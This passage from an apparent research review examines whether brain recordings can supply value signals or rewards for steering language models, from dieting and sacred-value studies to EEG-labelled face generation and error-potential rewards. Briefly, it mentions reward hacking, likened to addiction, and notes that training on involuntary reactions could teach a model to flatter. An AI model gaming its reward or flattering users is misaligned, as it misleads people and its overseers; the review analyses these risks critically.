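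Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to drug cues, and that this can last for years after they stop. They come to "want" the drug more while liking it the same or less. The resulting urges often conflict with a sincere desire to quit, as they do in Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

Other theories attribute addiction to withdrawal, habit or weakened self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal and poor self-control can contribute, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that finding money and a dealer takes more ingenuity than habit can explain. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* examines whether their theory extends to opioids. A builder doesn't need to settle this dispute, because under any of these theories the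 brain activity that drives drug use can conflict with what the person endorses.

A "wanting" signal could plausibly pass every test except the reflection test. Stress strengthens the response to an unchanged cue, as the fixed-words test requires, and vivid imagery can trigger the same urge as a physical cue, which fits the changed-words test. Stronger brain responses to drug cues may predict relapse, and stimulating dopamine increases pursuit. This evidence comes from different studies and species, so nobody has shown that one signal passes all four tests. Even so, the ventral striatum, where fMRI often finds value signals, also responds more strongly to drug cues in people who have used cocaine for longer. A builder who chose that area because it responds reliably to reward could end up with a vector for craving.

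### Taste and health in dieters

Temptation also conflicts with endorsed goals in people who aren't addicted. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned 37 people who said they were dieting. Participants rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. For each participant, the researchers picked one food she had rated neutral on both, then asked whether she would rather eat each of the other foods instead of that one. She answered on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", knowing that one of her choices would be carried out.

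The researchers classified 19 participants as self-controllers, who turned down most foods they liked but considered unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, vmPFC activity rose with how strongly participants preferred a food. This activity tracked both health and taste ratings in the self-controllers, but only taste ratings in the others.

A weighted sum describes this result:

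$$V = w_T T + w_H H$$

$T$ and $H$ are the taste and health ratings, and the weights $w_T$ and $w_H$ are how much each matters to the choice. Suppose that two dieters both rate a chocolate bar 2 for taste and −2 for health. The first gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0, so the bar is worth 2 to her, and she eats it. The second gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 1.5, so the bar is worth −1 to him, and he doesn't eat it. Both may sincerely want to stick to their diets, but only his value signal reflects that goal.

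Hare and colleagues' results don't establish that the vmPFC carries endorsed values in people with good self-control, because the study defined the groups by their choices and measured value from the same choices. If vmPFC activity tracks what people choose, it should reflect health in those who choose by health and not in those who don't. Hare and colleagues also didn't report how strongly each participant was committed to dieting, so some of those who chose by taste may have cared less about it.

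The preregistered replication, *Can we have a second helping?*, supports only part of the original finding. All 80 participants were dieting to lose or maintain weight, but only six met the original criteria for self-control. As planned, the researchers then relaxed the criteria, which gave them 15 self-controllers and 65 others. Health ratings again predicted vmPFC activity in the self-controllers ($p = 0.046$) and not in the others, but the difference between the groups was not significant ($p = 0.093$). The original study did not report this comparison, which is needed to show that the groups differ.

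The health effect was also significant only when the researchers selected a single voxel for each participant, not when they averaged over the whole region. A more robust result, found in both studies, is that people whose choices depended more on health also had vmPFC activity that depended more on it.

Hare and colleagues proposed that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) helps long-term considerations influence the vmPFC. However, dlPFC activity did not track health ratings in their data, which weakens the case for looking for endorsed goals there. The dlPFC was more active when people resisted temptation than when they gave in. In the replication, researchers found the same difference when they used each person's best voxel, but this method also produced the difference in white matter, which should have no such role. When they averaged over the dlPFC, the difference vanished.

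A person's vmPFC may not reflect her goal even when she is trying to follow it. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* describes cases in which the vmPFC continued to represent tastiness although the person's goal required otherwise, and suggests that the dlPFC then compensates. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* found that overlapping areas track a food's overall value, taste and health, so a builder could try to isolate the health signal. But that might only yield a vector for "healthy", a concept already available from text. The healthy choice also isn't always the one a dieter endorses, since she can endorse eating cake at her daughter's wedding.

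### Values that people refuse to sell

People don't trade off all of their values in this way. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, studied values that people wouldn't give up for money. In the scanner, 32 participants read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being", along with their opposites. They then chose one statement from each of 62 pairs. After the scan, they could offer to sell any of these answers for $1 to $100, but anyone who sold an answer had to sign a document stating the opposite. Berns and colleagues treated the answers that participants refused to sell as sacred values.

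The main analysis used brain activity from the first reading, before participants knew about the auction. Statements on topics where they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that other studies link to retrieving rules. Among areas that track value, the orbitofrontal cortex showed no difference, and two parietal areas responded more to topics on which people were willing to sell. If people refused to sell because the value was worth an enormous amount to them, these areas should have responded most to the topics on which they refused.

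Berns and colleagues concluded that people retrieve sacred values as rules about right and wrong instead of weighing gains and losses. If so, a builder who records only from reward areas could miss the values people hold most firmly.

The conclusion depends on reverse inference from the usual functions of these areas, but the researchers also checked it against participants' own accounts. They later asked participants whether each answer had been a matter of right and wrong or of costs and benefits, and the left TPJ had been more active for the answers attributed to right and wrong. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for the statements' length, phrasing and number of associations, and the ventrolateral effect remained when they excluded topics governed by law.

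Still, the study compared different sentences, many about killing on one side and soft drinks on the other. To keep the words the same, researchers would need to compare people who would sell a particular answer, such as "You believe in God", with people who would not. The lack of a difference in the orbitofrontal cortex is also weak evidence, because participants were only reading, and value signals in nearby areas are stronger when people make choices.

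Refusing to sell also cost participants little. Their final payment was the average over all the answers, sold or unsold. Asking the minimum price brought in about $50 per answer on average, so withholding one of the 62 answers reduced the payment by only about 80 cents. Some participants may have refused out of mild embarrassment. But they were instructed to value each answer on a scale of $1 to $100, so they may have behaved as if more was at stake.

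For steering, the biggest problem is that the comparison combined the statements participants had chosen with those they had rejected. "You are willing to kill an innocent human being" counted as sacred, and so did its opposite. The activity therefore indicates that a topic is non-negotiable for someone, but not which side they are on. A vector built from it might make a model treat killing as a matter of principle without making it oppose killing. The right amygdala responded more strongly only to the opposites of answers that people refused to sell. That response could help identify which side they are on, but it might just reflect the shock of reading something repugnant.

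### The person's own values or an understanding of morality

Other studies also try to measure what people themselves value. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. Their ratings averaged 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. These are clearly personal commitments, so a vector can faithfully encode values that people endorse and still be dangerous.

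The brain results don't match those of Berns and colleagues. Sacred values produced less activity in the dlPFC, the parietal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, which makes up much of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. The tasks may explain the difference, since these participants were rating their willingness to fight and those in the Berns study were only reading. Either way, a builder can't assume that more activity in this part of the brain means a more sacred value.

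*Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* reports that moral and financial values correlate with activity in different brain regions. The subjective value of delayed money was associated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Moral subjective value was associated with more activity in the anterior insula and less in the right TPJ and the dlPFC. This study comes closer to measuring a person's own values than the one by Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which readers judged harm caused by characters in stories. But the anterior insula also responds to large rewards and large penalties, so part of the moral signal might reflect salience.

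*Neural responses reveal associations between personal values and value-based decisions* (Chuang, Su and Goh, 2020) used questionnaires to measure how much people valued hedonism (pleasure) and security, and scanned 40 of them while they accepted or rejected gambles for points. In people who valued hedonism more, activity in the striatum and right dlPFC rose more as losing became more likely. In people who valued security more, activity in the right amygdala and an inferior frontal area rose less as the stakes grew.

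The questionnaire asks about the participants' own commitments. Chuang and colleagues found that people with different scores respond differently to gambles, but they did not decode the commitments themselves from brain activity. A personality trait that affects both the scores and the responses could explain the difference. The difference also isn't a pattern that appears when someone thinks about security or acts to protect it, so there is no obvious way to turn it into a steering vector.

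### Whether a brief recording can contain a lasting value

One argument against all of this research is that endorsed values are the wrong kind of thing to look for in a scan. *The neural correlates of value hierarchies* reports that most researchers define a personal value as a broad, ideal goal that applies across situations. Someone can value honesty for forty years, including while she is asleep. An hour-long scan records only her brain activity during that hour, so, on this argument, it can't capture a disposition that lasts for decades.

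The recording could still contain evidence of the disposition. Berns and colleagues asked participants to choose between the same statements again 6 to 14 months later. On topics where participants had refused to sell, 96.4% of the answers were the same, a higher share than for other topics. Brief responses to a statement can therefore differ depending on how stable people's views on the topic are.

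Defenders of brain-anchored steering can add that many choices under conflict together reveal a lasting value. One decision to turn down chocolate is weak evidence of how much someone cares about her health, but fifty such decisions give a reasonable estimate of $w_H$. To study honesty, researchers could put people in many situations where they would gain by lying and record their brain activity in each.

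Repeated choice trials can show what a person usually chooses, which may not be what they endorse. The 65 dieters with less self-control in the replication accepted 73% of the foods that they liked but considered unhealthy. Because they were dieting, these choices are poor evidence of what they endorse. Fifty more trials would measure the strength of the temptation more precisely, but would not show whether they endorse giving in to it.

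Choices made away from temptation would be more informative. For example, a dieter could decide in the morning whether to have sweets within reach that evening, or pay to have them removed. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight, when they can soon smoke. Their decisions mid-flight might be closer to what they endorse, but they might also underestimate how strong the craving will be, so a calm choice isn't proof of endorsement. Researchers would have to check that the same value appears on different days and in different situations, which would take much more than one scanning session.

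### What a scan could add to asking people

The reflection test requires researchers to know what a person endorses, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her. If they train a decoder on her answers and then judge it by how well it reproduces them, the decoder seems to add only cost and noise. This objection is stronger than the one about lasting values because it applies even if the decoder works.

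A common objection to relying on people's reports of their values is that people may lie, contradict themselves or struggle to put their values into words. Berns and colleagues note that participants may give reasons they think are socially acceptable. In their study, people offered to sell their answers for real money more often than they had said they would when the money was hypothetical.

Robinson and Berridge describe a study with an even sharper conflict. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. They said that both were placebos and that they were choosing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Counting button presses, without a brain scan, was enough to reveal something real that their reports had missed. But this was apparently "wanting", not a value they endorsed, so a signal that disagrees with what someone says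 isn't necessarily closer to their real values.

If people are merely inconsistent, it is usually better to ask again. Suppose that a report and a brain reading each measure how strongly someone endorses a value, with independent errors whose variances are $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. The best weighted average of the two has an error variance of

$$\frac{1}{1/\sigma_q^2 + 1/\sigma_b^2}$$

If a person's report has a variance of 1 and the brain reading has a variance of 9, combining them gives a variance of 0.9. These numbers are invented, but fMRI readings of single trials are very noisy. Asking the person a second time and averaging two equally good, independent reports would reduce the variance to 0.5. Even someone who can't describe her values may be able to say which of two examples is closer to them.

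Insincerity is different, because a person who lies once may give the same lie every time. Brain data might help if researchers trained the decoder on people with no reason to lie and showed that it also works on people who have one. But someone who wants a model to reflect her own values has little reason to deceive its builder, so brain data would offer this advantage mostly when builders use data from people with something to hide.

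A fair test would check whether the brain signal $b$ helps predict the answer $c$ that people settle on after months of reflection, once we know what they say now, $q$, and their past choices, $h$. If it does, $P(c \mid q, h, b)$ should predict $c$ better than $P(c \mid q, h)$. Berns and colleagues collected later answers but used them to check stability, not to test whether brain activity could predict which answers would change. Until a study of this kind succeeds, there is little reason to prefer a scan to a careful interview and a record of choices.

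### Build on values shared with other mammals

Developers could also use neuroscience without decoding any individual's values. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) propose grounding the goals of AI systems in what is known about emotion and motivation in mammals. They suggest that human values might have three components. The first is the set of reward systems that all mammals share: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. The second consists of specifically human elaborations of these systems, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts. The third is what people have added through deliberation and thousands of years of culture.

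An AI system that began with this information would have a better initial guess about what people value. Sarma and colleagues argue that it could then learn from fewer examples, with less risk of doing harm while learning. Their short position paper contains no experiments. They acknowledge that many findings in biology and psychology may not be reproducible, and they recommend a programme of replications as the first step.

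The main objection is that copying human reward systems would copy their faults. Sarma and colleagues themselves compare addiction to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers intended. They ask whether extra components could make simulated animals less susceptible. Mineault and colleagues raise the wider worry that people wage war and favour their own groups, and they recommend copying only the brain's beneficial properties.

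Selective copying requires a standard for what is beneficial. In Sarma and colleagues' scheme, that standard would have to come from the third component, deliberation and culture, which has the least to do with other mammals and which people have already written about at length. Keeping only the pleasant systems wouldn't be enough, because rage can move someone to defend a stranger, and caring for their own children can make parents unfair to other children.

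## Turn the brain signal into a steering vector

Suppose a builder has found brain activity that reliably tracks how much a person values things. A language model can't use a pattern of voxels directly, so the builder has to connect the two. The builder can fit a map from the model's activations to the brain signal and steer along the direction that best predicts it. Or they can use the signal only to sort items into liked and not liked, then compare the model's activations for the two groups. They can also give the model the signal as an extra input or as a reward during training. This choice determines how much of the person's state reaches the model, however good the recording is.

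### Derive the direction from a fitted map

Let $X$ hold the model's activations, with one row for each time the person reads a text, and let $Y$ hold the recordings, with one column per voxel. The builder chooses a contrast $c$, which gives each voxel a weight. If the weights come from a value decoder, $Yc$ is one number per reading that estimates how much the person valued what the text described. Ridge regression fits a direction $w$ to these numbers in the same way as it fits weights to a single voxel. Setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives $X^\top X w + \lambda w = X^\top Yc$, so

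$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y c$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the direction in the model's activations that best predicts the contrast, given the penalty $\lambda$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the activations raises the predicted brain signal by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, which is why a builder might use $w$ as a steering vector.

Now suppose that the person reads every text several times, in different states. Split the signal into two parts, $Yc = m + d$. Here $m$ is the average signal for each text, and $d$ is how far each reading departs from that average. The departures for any one text sum to zero, and every reading of text $i$ has the same row of activations, $x_i$. It follows that

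$$X^\top d = \sum_i x_i \sum_t d_{it} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top m$$

The steering vector can't capture differences in the brain signal that arise while the text stays the same, because the activations are the same for every reading of a text. The fixed-words test looks for exactly these differences, so a brain signal can pass it perfectly and have no effect on the steering vector. More data, a better scanner or a different penalty won't change this.

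Recording people in only one state still leaves the builder unable to separate the effect of that state from the effect of the words.

### See what happens to hunger

A small example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A woman reads four words before lunch and again after it, and a value decoder gives these readings:

| Word | Hungry | Sated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 9 | 1 | 5 |
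| Cake | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Brick | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model's input contains only the words, the best the map can do is predict the averages, which are 5 for food and 1 for everything else. (The small shrinkage from the penalty doesn't matter here.) The eight readings have a mean of 3, and their squared distances from it add up to 72. The predictions account for 32 of this:

$$R^2 = \frac{4(5-3)^2 + 4(1-3)^2}{72} = \frac{32}{72} \approx 44\%$$

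The vector points from the activations for brick and stone towards those for bread and cake, so it represents food rather than hunger. It also loses the information that she prefers bread when she is hungry and cake when she is full. Someone could get almost the same vector without scanning anyone, by contrasting a list of foods with a list of building materials.

The builder could not detect this from the score. An $R^2$ of 44% is more than ten times what GPT2-XL achieved on Pereira's sentences with contiguous splits, so the builder could easily conclude that the map had captured value. But the 56% of the variance it missed contains everything that depends on the woman's state.

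One possible remedy is to fit the map to the change between states. Subtracting the sated readings from the hungry ones gives 8 for bread, 4 for cake and 0 for brick and stone. The vector then points mainly towards bread and less towards cake, so it roughly means "things she values more when she is hungry". This is more personal than "food", and a builder might not guess it from text. But it is still a property of words and doesn't indicate whether she is hungry now, so a model steered with it would presumably write more about bread at all times.

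### Write the person's state into the text

The activations can reflect hunger if the input mentions it. The builder could put "I haven't eaten since yesterday" before each word for the first set of readings and "I've just had a big lunch" for the second. The two readings of "bread" then have different rows in $X$, so the part of the signal that used to cancel out can influence the vector.

The extent depends on what the activations distinguish. Let $F$ be 1 for food and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be 1 when the text describes the reader as hungry and 0 otherwise.

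| What the map can use | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| $F$ alone | 44% |
| $F$ and $H$ | 69% |
| $F$, $H$ and the combination $FH$ | 94% |

With only $F$ and $H$, the map has to add the same amount for hunger to every word, so it predicts that a brick is worth 2.5 to a hungry person and −0.5 to a sated one. With the combination, the best fit is

$$\text{value} = 1 + F + 6FH$$

which gives 8 for food when she is hungry, 2 for food when she is sated and 1 for bricks and stones at any time. The remaining 6% is her changing preference between bread and cake. A large language model probably has activations that correspond to the combination, because it processes the word "bread" in the context of the sentence about hunger. If it doesn't, a linear map can't create them.

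This solves the mathematical problem, but the brain recordings contribute less. The sentence about lunch supplies the state, and a builder could contrast the two sentences directly, as in ordinary activation steering. The recordings supply the weights, such as the 6 that hunger adds to the value of food for the woman in the example. Another person's weight might be 2. A builder could also get these weights by asking both people to rate or bid for the food.

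The builder also has to know which states to mention. If the woman is on a diet or has just had bad news, and the text doesn't say so, the effect on her brain activity cancels out or ends up in the error term, as before. So writing the state into the text works best for states that somebody has already noticed and put into words, which are the ones that least require a brain scan.

### Label the things a person likes

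A builder can also ignore the strength of the signal and use it only to sort items. The steering vector is then the difference between the average activations for items that produced a strong value response and for those that didn't:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{liked}} - \bar{x}_{\text{not liked}}$$

The fitted map's ridge direction becomes proportional to $v$ if the builder replaces $Yc$ with 1 for liked items and −1 for the others, uses equal numbers of both, and makes the penalty $\lambda$ very large. These labels don't distinguish liking something a little from liking it a lot, but the builder needs only a yes-or-no reading for each item, which even EEG can provide.

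In the lunch example, labels from the hungry session would mark bread and cake as liked, and the vector would mean "food". After lunch, with a cut-off of 2, only cake would be marked as liked, and the vector would mean something closer to "dessert". The two sessions produce different vectors because the labels depend on her state, but each vector encodes features of the things she liked at the time, not her liking or hunger.

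### Generate faces that a person finds attractive

Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) used this approach with pictures in *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images*. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce images and another learns to judge them. Once trained, the first network turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture of a face. Adding a direction to the latent vector changes the face, much as adding a steering vector to a model's activations changes the text it produces.

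Thirty volunteers looked at hundreds of generated faces, one at a time, and paid attention to those they found attractive, without pressing anything. A classifier used their EEG to mark faces as attractive or not, and the researchers combined the latent vectors of the marked faces to generate new ones for each person. According to the University of Helsinki, where several of the researchers worked, the volunteers then judged these faces in a double-blind comparison with matched controls, and the new faces fit their preferences with over 80% accuracy.

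The result is striking because people often struggle to explain what they find attractive, and the volunteers never had to describe it. Using new faces also tested whether the preferences carried over to unfamiliar items. However, some of the 80% may reflect tastes that nearly everyone shares. Spapé told Tech Monitor that the men in the study found much the same faces attractive, while the women's preferences varied more. Ruotsalo, who led the project, acknowledged to Digital Trends that some generated faces looked alike but maintained that the model captured personal features. Comparing a face made from a volunteer's own responses with one made from somebody else's helps separate personal tastes from shared ones. If she likes both equally, her brain data haven't revealed anything personal.

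The vector also depends on which faces the network can produce. Tech Monitor reports that the training images showed celebrities, few of them people of colour, and that the generated faces had little racial diversity as a result. If most of the faces a person finds attractive in such a set are smiling, smiling becomes part of the vector even if the person doesn't care about it. The same problem arises with a language model when the items a person likes share a topic, length or style.

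### What the EEG response adds to the instruction

Digital Trends identifies the brain response in this work as the P300, a positive voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant to the current task. The P300 marked attractive faces because the researchers had asked people to attend to them, not because it is specific to beauty.

*Brain-Supervised Image Editing* (Davis, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2022) demonstrates this. Thirty people looked for one feature at a time, such as dark hair, a smile or old age, while a new face appeared every half second. The same dark-haired faces produced a larger positive response when people were looking for dark hair than when they were looking for blond hair. So the response passes the fixed-words test, but it indicates only that a face matched what the person was looking for. The builder has to get the feature itself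 from the instruction. An earlier study from the same group, *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020), describes its images as matching participants' intentions, but the researchers had asked participants to focus on particular perceptual categories, such as old or young faces.

Davis and colleagues also tested whether the brain labels were as useful as labels made by hand. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression from the faces' 512-number latent vectors $z$ to the brain-based scores, and took its direction $W$. They then edited new faces with

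$$\hat{z} = z + \alpha W$$

for $\alpha$ from 1 to 4. As controls, they used directions from manual labels, from shuffled brain labels and from random numbers. An independent rater judged how well each edited face matched the intended feature. The table gives the average improvement over the unedited face, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the direction | All features | Smiling | Dark hair |
|---|---|---|---|
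| Brain labels | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Manual labels | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Shuffled brain labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random direction | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The brain labels clearly worked, since shuffling them removed nearly all of the improvement. The manual labels did significantly better overall, although Davis and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The gap is unsurprising, because the classifier learned from the manual labels which brain responses counted as matches. For features such as hair colour, its output is mostly a noisy copy of what the researchers already knew. The method is more useful for attractiveness, because the researchers can't look up the right answer.

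### Random errors weaken the vector, but systematic errors turn it

Mistakes in the labels matter less than one might expect if they are random. Suppose that half the items are truly liked and that each brain label is right with probability $p$, regardless of the item. Both groups then contain some items that belong in the other, and the expected vector is

$$v_{\text{noisy}} = (2p - 1)\,(\mu_{\text{liked}} - \mu_{\text{not liked}})$$

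where $\mu$ stands for the true group averages. With $p = 0.7$, the vector is 40% as long as it should be but points the same way, and the builder can compensate by increasing $\alpha$.

Getting an equally precise direction from EEG takes about six times as many labels ($1/0.4^2$), because random variation between items doesn't shrink with the signal. Davis and colleagues point out that people can view two faces a second, which is faster than labelling by hand. But if someone could click a reliable answer every two seconds, EEG would collect only four times as many labels in the same time, so the clicks would still give the more precise vector.

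Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data won't remove them. If unusual faces also produce a P300, the vector will point partly towards unusual faces. A builder can check for another such error by asking participants to look for unattractive faces in a separate session. If the response switches to those faces, it probably reflects what the task requires rather than attractiveness itself.

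Even correct labels may capture preferences that the person rejects. The University of Helsinki quotes Spapé as saying that the technique could identify stereotypes or implicit bias. That could be useful, but a steering vector built from the same responses would put the bias into the model.

### Give the model the brain signal as a separate input

If a brain signal has its own input to a model, it can affect the model even when the words stay the same. *AAD-LLM* (Jiang, Dindar and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for listening. When two people talk at once, the sound is the same whichever of them a listener is following, so a language model that receives only the audio can't determine whose words to summarize.

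Jiang and colleagues used recordings from six epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes, who followed one of two simultaneous conversations against background noise. Their system first groups thousands of voices into eight clusters by their acoustic properties. A small network then infers from the brain recording which cluster the attended voice belongs to. Finally, the system converts that cluster's average voice into an extra input for Qwen2-Audio, an existing audio language model that also receives the sound and the question.

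Separating the steps let the researchers train the system with very little brain data. The brain decoder needed only minutes of recordings. To teach the language model to use the extra input, the researchers trained it on about 85 hours of mixed speech. This training needed no brain recordings, because they picked one of the two voices at random and treated it as the attended one.

The system identified the attended speaker 94.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a method that used only the sound. Forty people rated how well its answers matched what a listener following that speaker should have heard. Its summaries scored 3.69 out of 5, almost the same as when the researchers supplied the correct voice cluster (3.72). A version of Qwen2-Audio that received one of the voices at random scored 2.41. The system's answers also remained good when both speakers discussed similar topics, so it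 wasn't relying only on the question to identify the speaker.

At first, the extra input often had no effect on the model's output, even after training. Jiang and colleagues fixed this by having the model write out the attended voice's cluster and both speakers' clusters before answering. Anyone who adds a brain signal to a language model should therefore check that changing the signal changes the output.

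The system preserves a fact about the listener that the sound doesn't contain and that a fitted map from text would lose. But that fact carries very little information. Choosing among eight clusters takes at most three bits, and choosing between two equally likely speakers takes one. At 94.4% accuracy, the brain supplies about 0.69 bits per sentence. All the detail in the answer comes from the audio and the language model.

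Jiang and colleagues decode which voice a listener is attending to, though they call this "intention decoding". A listener may follow a conversation because she enjoys it or because she suspects that the speaker is lying about her, and both cases get the same label. Jiang and colleagues list task goals and perceived emotional significance as signals for future work. They also suggest that eye gaze, head direction or explicit commands could indicate the listener's focus instead, so a brain recording is worthwhile only where these are unavailable or too slow.

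Results from EEG and MEG, which record brain activity without surgery, need particular care. *CoupleFlow* reports that classifiers using these recordings often reach 95 to 97% accuracy from one second of data, but largely through shortcuts. The training and test data come from the same trials, so a classifier can recognize the trial. It can also detect that the listener is looking at the speaker. A builder should hold out whole trials and test whether decoding still works when people keep their eyes on a neutral point.

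Short, Basart and Erisken (2026), in *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, used EEG from people reading as a separate input to change how much weight Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, gave to different words in its early layers. Accuracy on reading comprehension rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, and control experiments with shuffled or misaligned EEG indicated that the timing of the brain signal mattered. The improvement was clearest with EEG averaged across people during task-specific reading. Averaging removes what is particular to one reader, so these gains are evidence about which words people generally process more closely during a task, not about any individual's aims.

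### Use error signals as a reward

A builder can also use the brain signal as feedback during training, rather than supplying it while the model runs. Most of this work uses error-related potentials, changes in EEG that occur when a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage is that people produce these signals involuntarily, so they don't have to stop and give a rating.

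Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from five people as they watched a program play three simple grid games, including a maze. A decoder learned to distinguish wrong moves from right ones using these recordings. Given a random wrong move and a random right move from the maze, it would rank the wrong one as the more likely error 89% of the time. The figures for the other two games were 83% and 77%.

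The simplest way to use these signals is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the decoder detects an error. This worked, but a person had to watch all of the roughly 2,000 moves the program made during training. Xu and colleagues therefore showed people a small number of games beforehand, learned a reward function from their responses, and used that function during training. This required 76% fewer responses, and the program learned about 2.25 times as fast as it did without human feedback.

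The decoder also worked in games it hadn't been trained on. When trained on a game about catching an egg, it scored 0.81 in the maze, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A decoder trained on the third game scored 0.69. This is encouraging for the changed-words test, because the pictures and moves differed between games while the judgement that something had gone wrong stayed the same.

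But an error signal may reflect surprise rather than disapproval. If a program usually moves correctly, its mistakes are also its most unexpected moves. An experimenter could separate the two by having the program blunder most of the time, so that good moves are the surprising ones. If the signal reflects disapproval, it should still follow the blunders. Xu and colleagues also mention a separate brain response to ungrammatical sentences, so a builder who records people reading a chatbot's answers would have to show that the decoder responds to bad advice and not just to clumsy wording.

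### Check whose judgement the reward contains

Later studies make the method look more general, but they also show how easily a reward can lose its connection to the person. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability of an error signal, $p_{\text{ErrP}}$, and the robot received a reward that included

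$$r_t = 1 - p_{\text{ErrP}}$$

Late in training, the robot succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none when it received only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions. With a detailed reward that Kim designed by hand, it succeeded in 54%. Kim takes the results as evidence that the feedback brought the robot's behaviour closer to people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping a safe distance from objects.

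But nobody watched this robot. During the simulation, Kim replayed EEG from an older dataset, in which 12 people had observed a different robot, so something other than their judgement must have determined which responses went with which movements. The study shows that a reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but it can't show that the robot learned what any of the 12 people wanted.

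In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the simulated robot. They measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex by shining near-infrared light through the skull (fNIRS). A decoder then estimated whether each of the robot's actions was close to optimal.

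Santaniello and colleagues compared several ways of using this estimate. Adding it to the algorithm's estimate of an action's long-term value helped most. Using it to choose which past experiences the algorithm learned from helped a little, and adding it to the reward made little or no difference. When they added random errors to the decoder's output, the gains shrank, so the decoded signal contributed to learning.

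The labels used to train the decoder came from near-optimal robot controllers, not from the participants. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not reflect what participants thought of the robot's actions. If a participant prefers a slow, careful robot, her disagreement with the controller is treated as a decoding error during training. It would be better to have participants rate some of the actions, train the decoder on those ratings, and test it on actions where their ratings differ from the controller's.

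In all three studies, the task still had its own reward. Xu and colleagues multiplied the human contribution by $3e^{-n/80}$ after $n$ games, so its weight fell from 3 at the start to about 0.15 after 240 games. Brain feedback helped the program reach a goal sooner, but the researchers had already chosen the goal. Without that goal, error signals would indicate that something was wrong but not what the person wanted instead.

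An involuntary reaction is also a poor guide to the values a person endorses. A reader may flinch at honest criticism that she is later grateful for, and a model trained on her first reaction would learn to flatter her. Explicit ratings can have the same problem, but a person can at least think before giving a rating.

### Take the direction from text and the strength from the brain

A builder can combine a text-derived vector with a separate brain input. Let $v$ be an ordinary steering vector, such as one for recommending food, and let $b$ be a current reading of how hungry the person is. The model then runs with

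$$h' = h + \alpha\, b\, v$$

The text specifies what the vector is about, and the brain reading determines how strongly to apply it. This suits a general value signal, which doesn't specify what is being valued. It also preserves variation that the fitted map loses, since $b$ can change while the words stay the same.

The benefit depends on how reliable the reading is. In the lunch example, suppose that a decoder identifies whether the woman is hungry with probability $q$. If it reports hunger, the best prediction for the value of food is $8q + 2(1-q)$, and if it reports that she is full, the best prediction is $2q + 8(1-q)$. The share of variance explained is

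$$R^2 = \frac{32 + 36(2q-1)^2}{72}$$

A perfect decoder would explain 94%, the same as writing the correct state into the text. One that is right 80% of the time would explain 62% and would apply the wrong strength one time in five. One that does no better than chance would explain the original 44%.

If the woman can type "I'm hungry", that is easier and more accurate than reading her brain signal. The brain reading is useful mainly when she can't report her state or when it changes faster than she can report it, as when a listener switches between voices in a crowded room. Long-term values rarely change that quickly, so this design is better suited to momentary wants and attention than to what a person endorses.

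## Test what the finished vector encodes

Even a valid brain signal can produce a vector that encodes something else, because the stimuli, the map and the structure of the model's activations all affect the result. The builder therefore also has to test what the vector does to the model. Two papers report brain-derived steering with enough controls to examine closely. Neither claims to have found a value, and simpler explanations for both results are hard to rule out.

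### A vector for common words

Sandro Andric's *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* uses MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories. Andric measured how closely signals from pairs of sensors were synchronized at 4 to 8 cycles a second, and compressed the measurements from each two-second window into 128 numbers. Andric then built a "word atlas" that gives every word its own 128 numbers.

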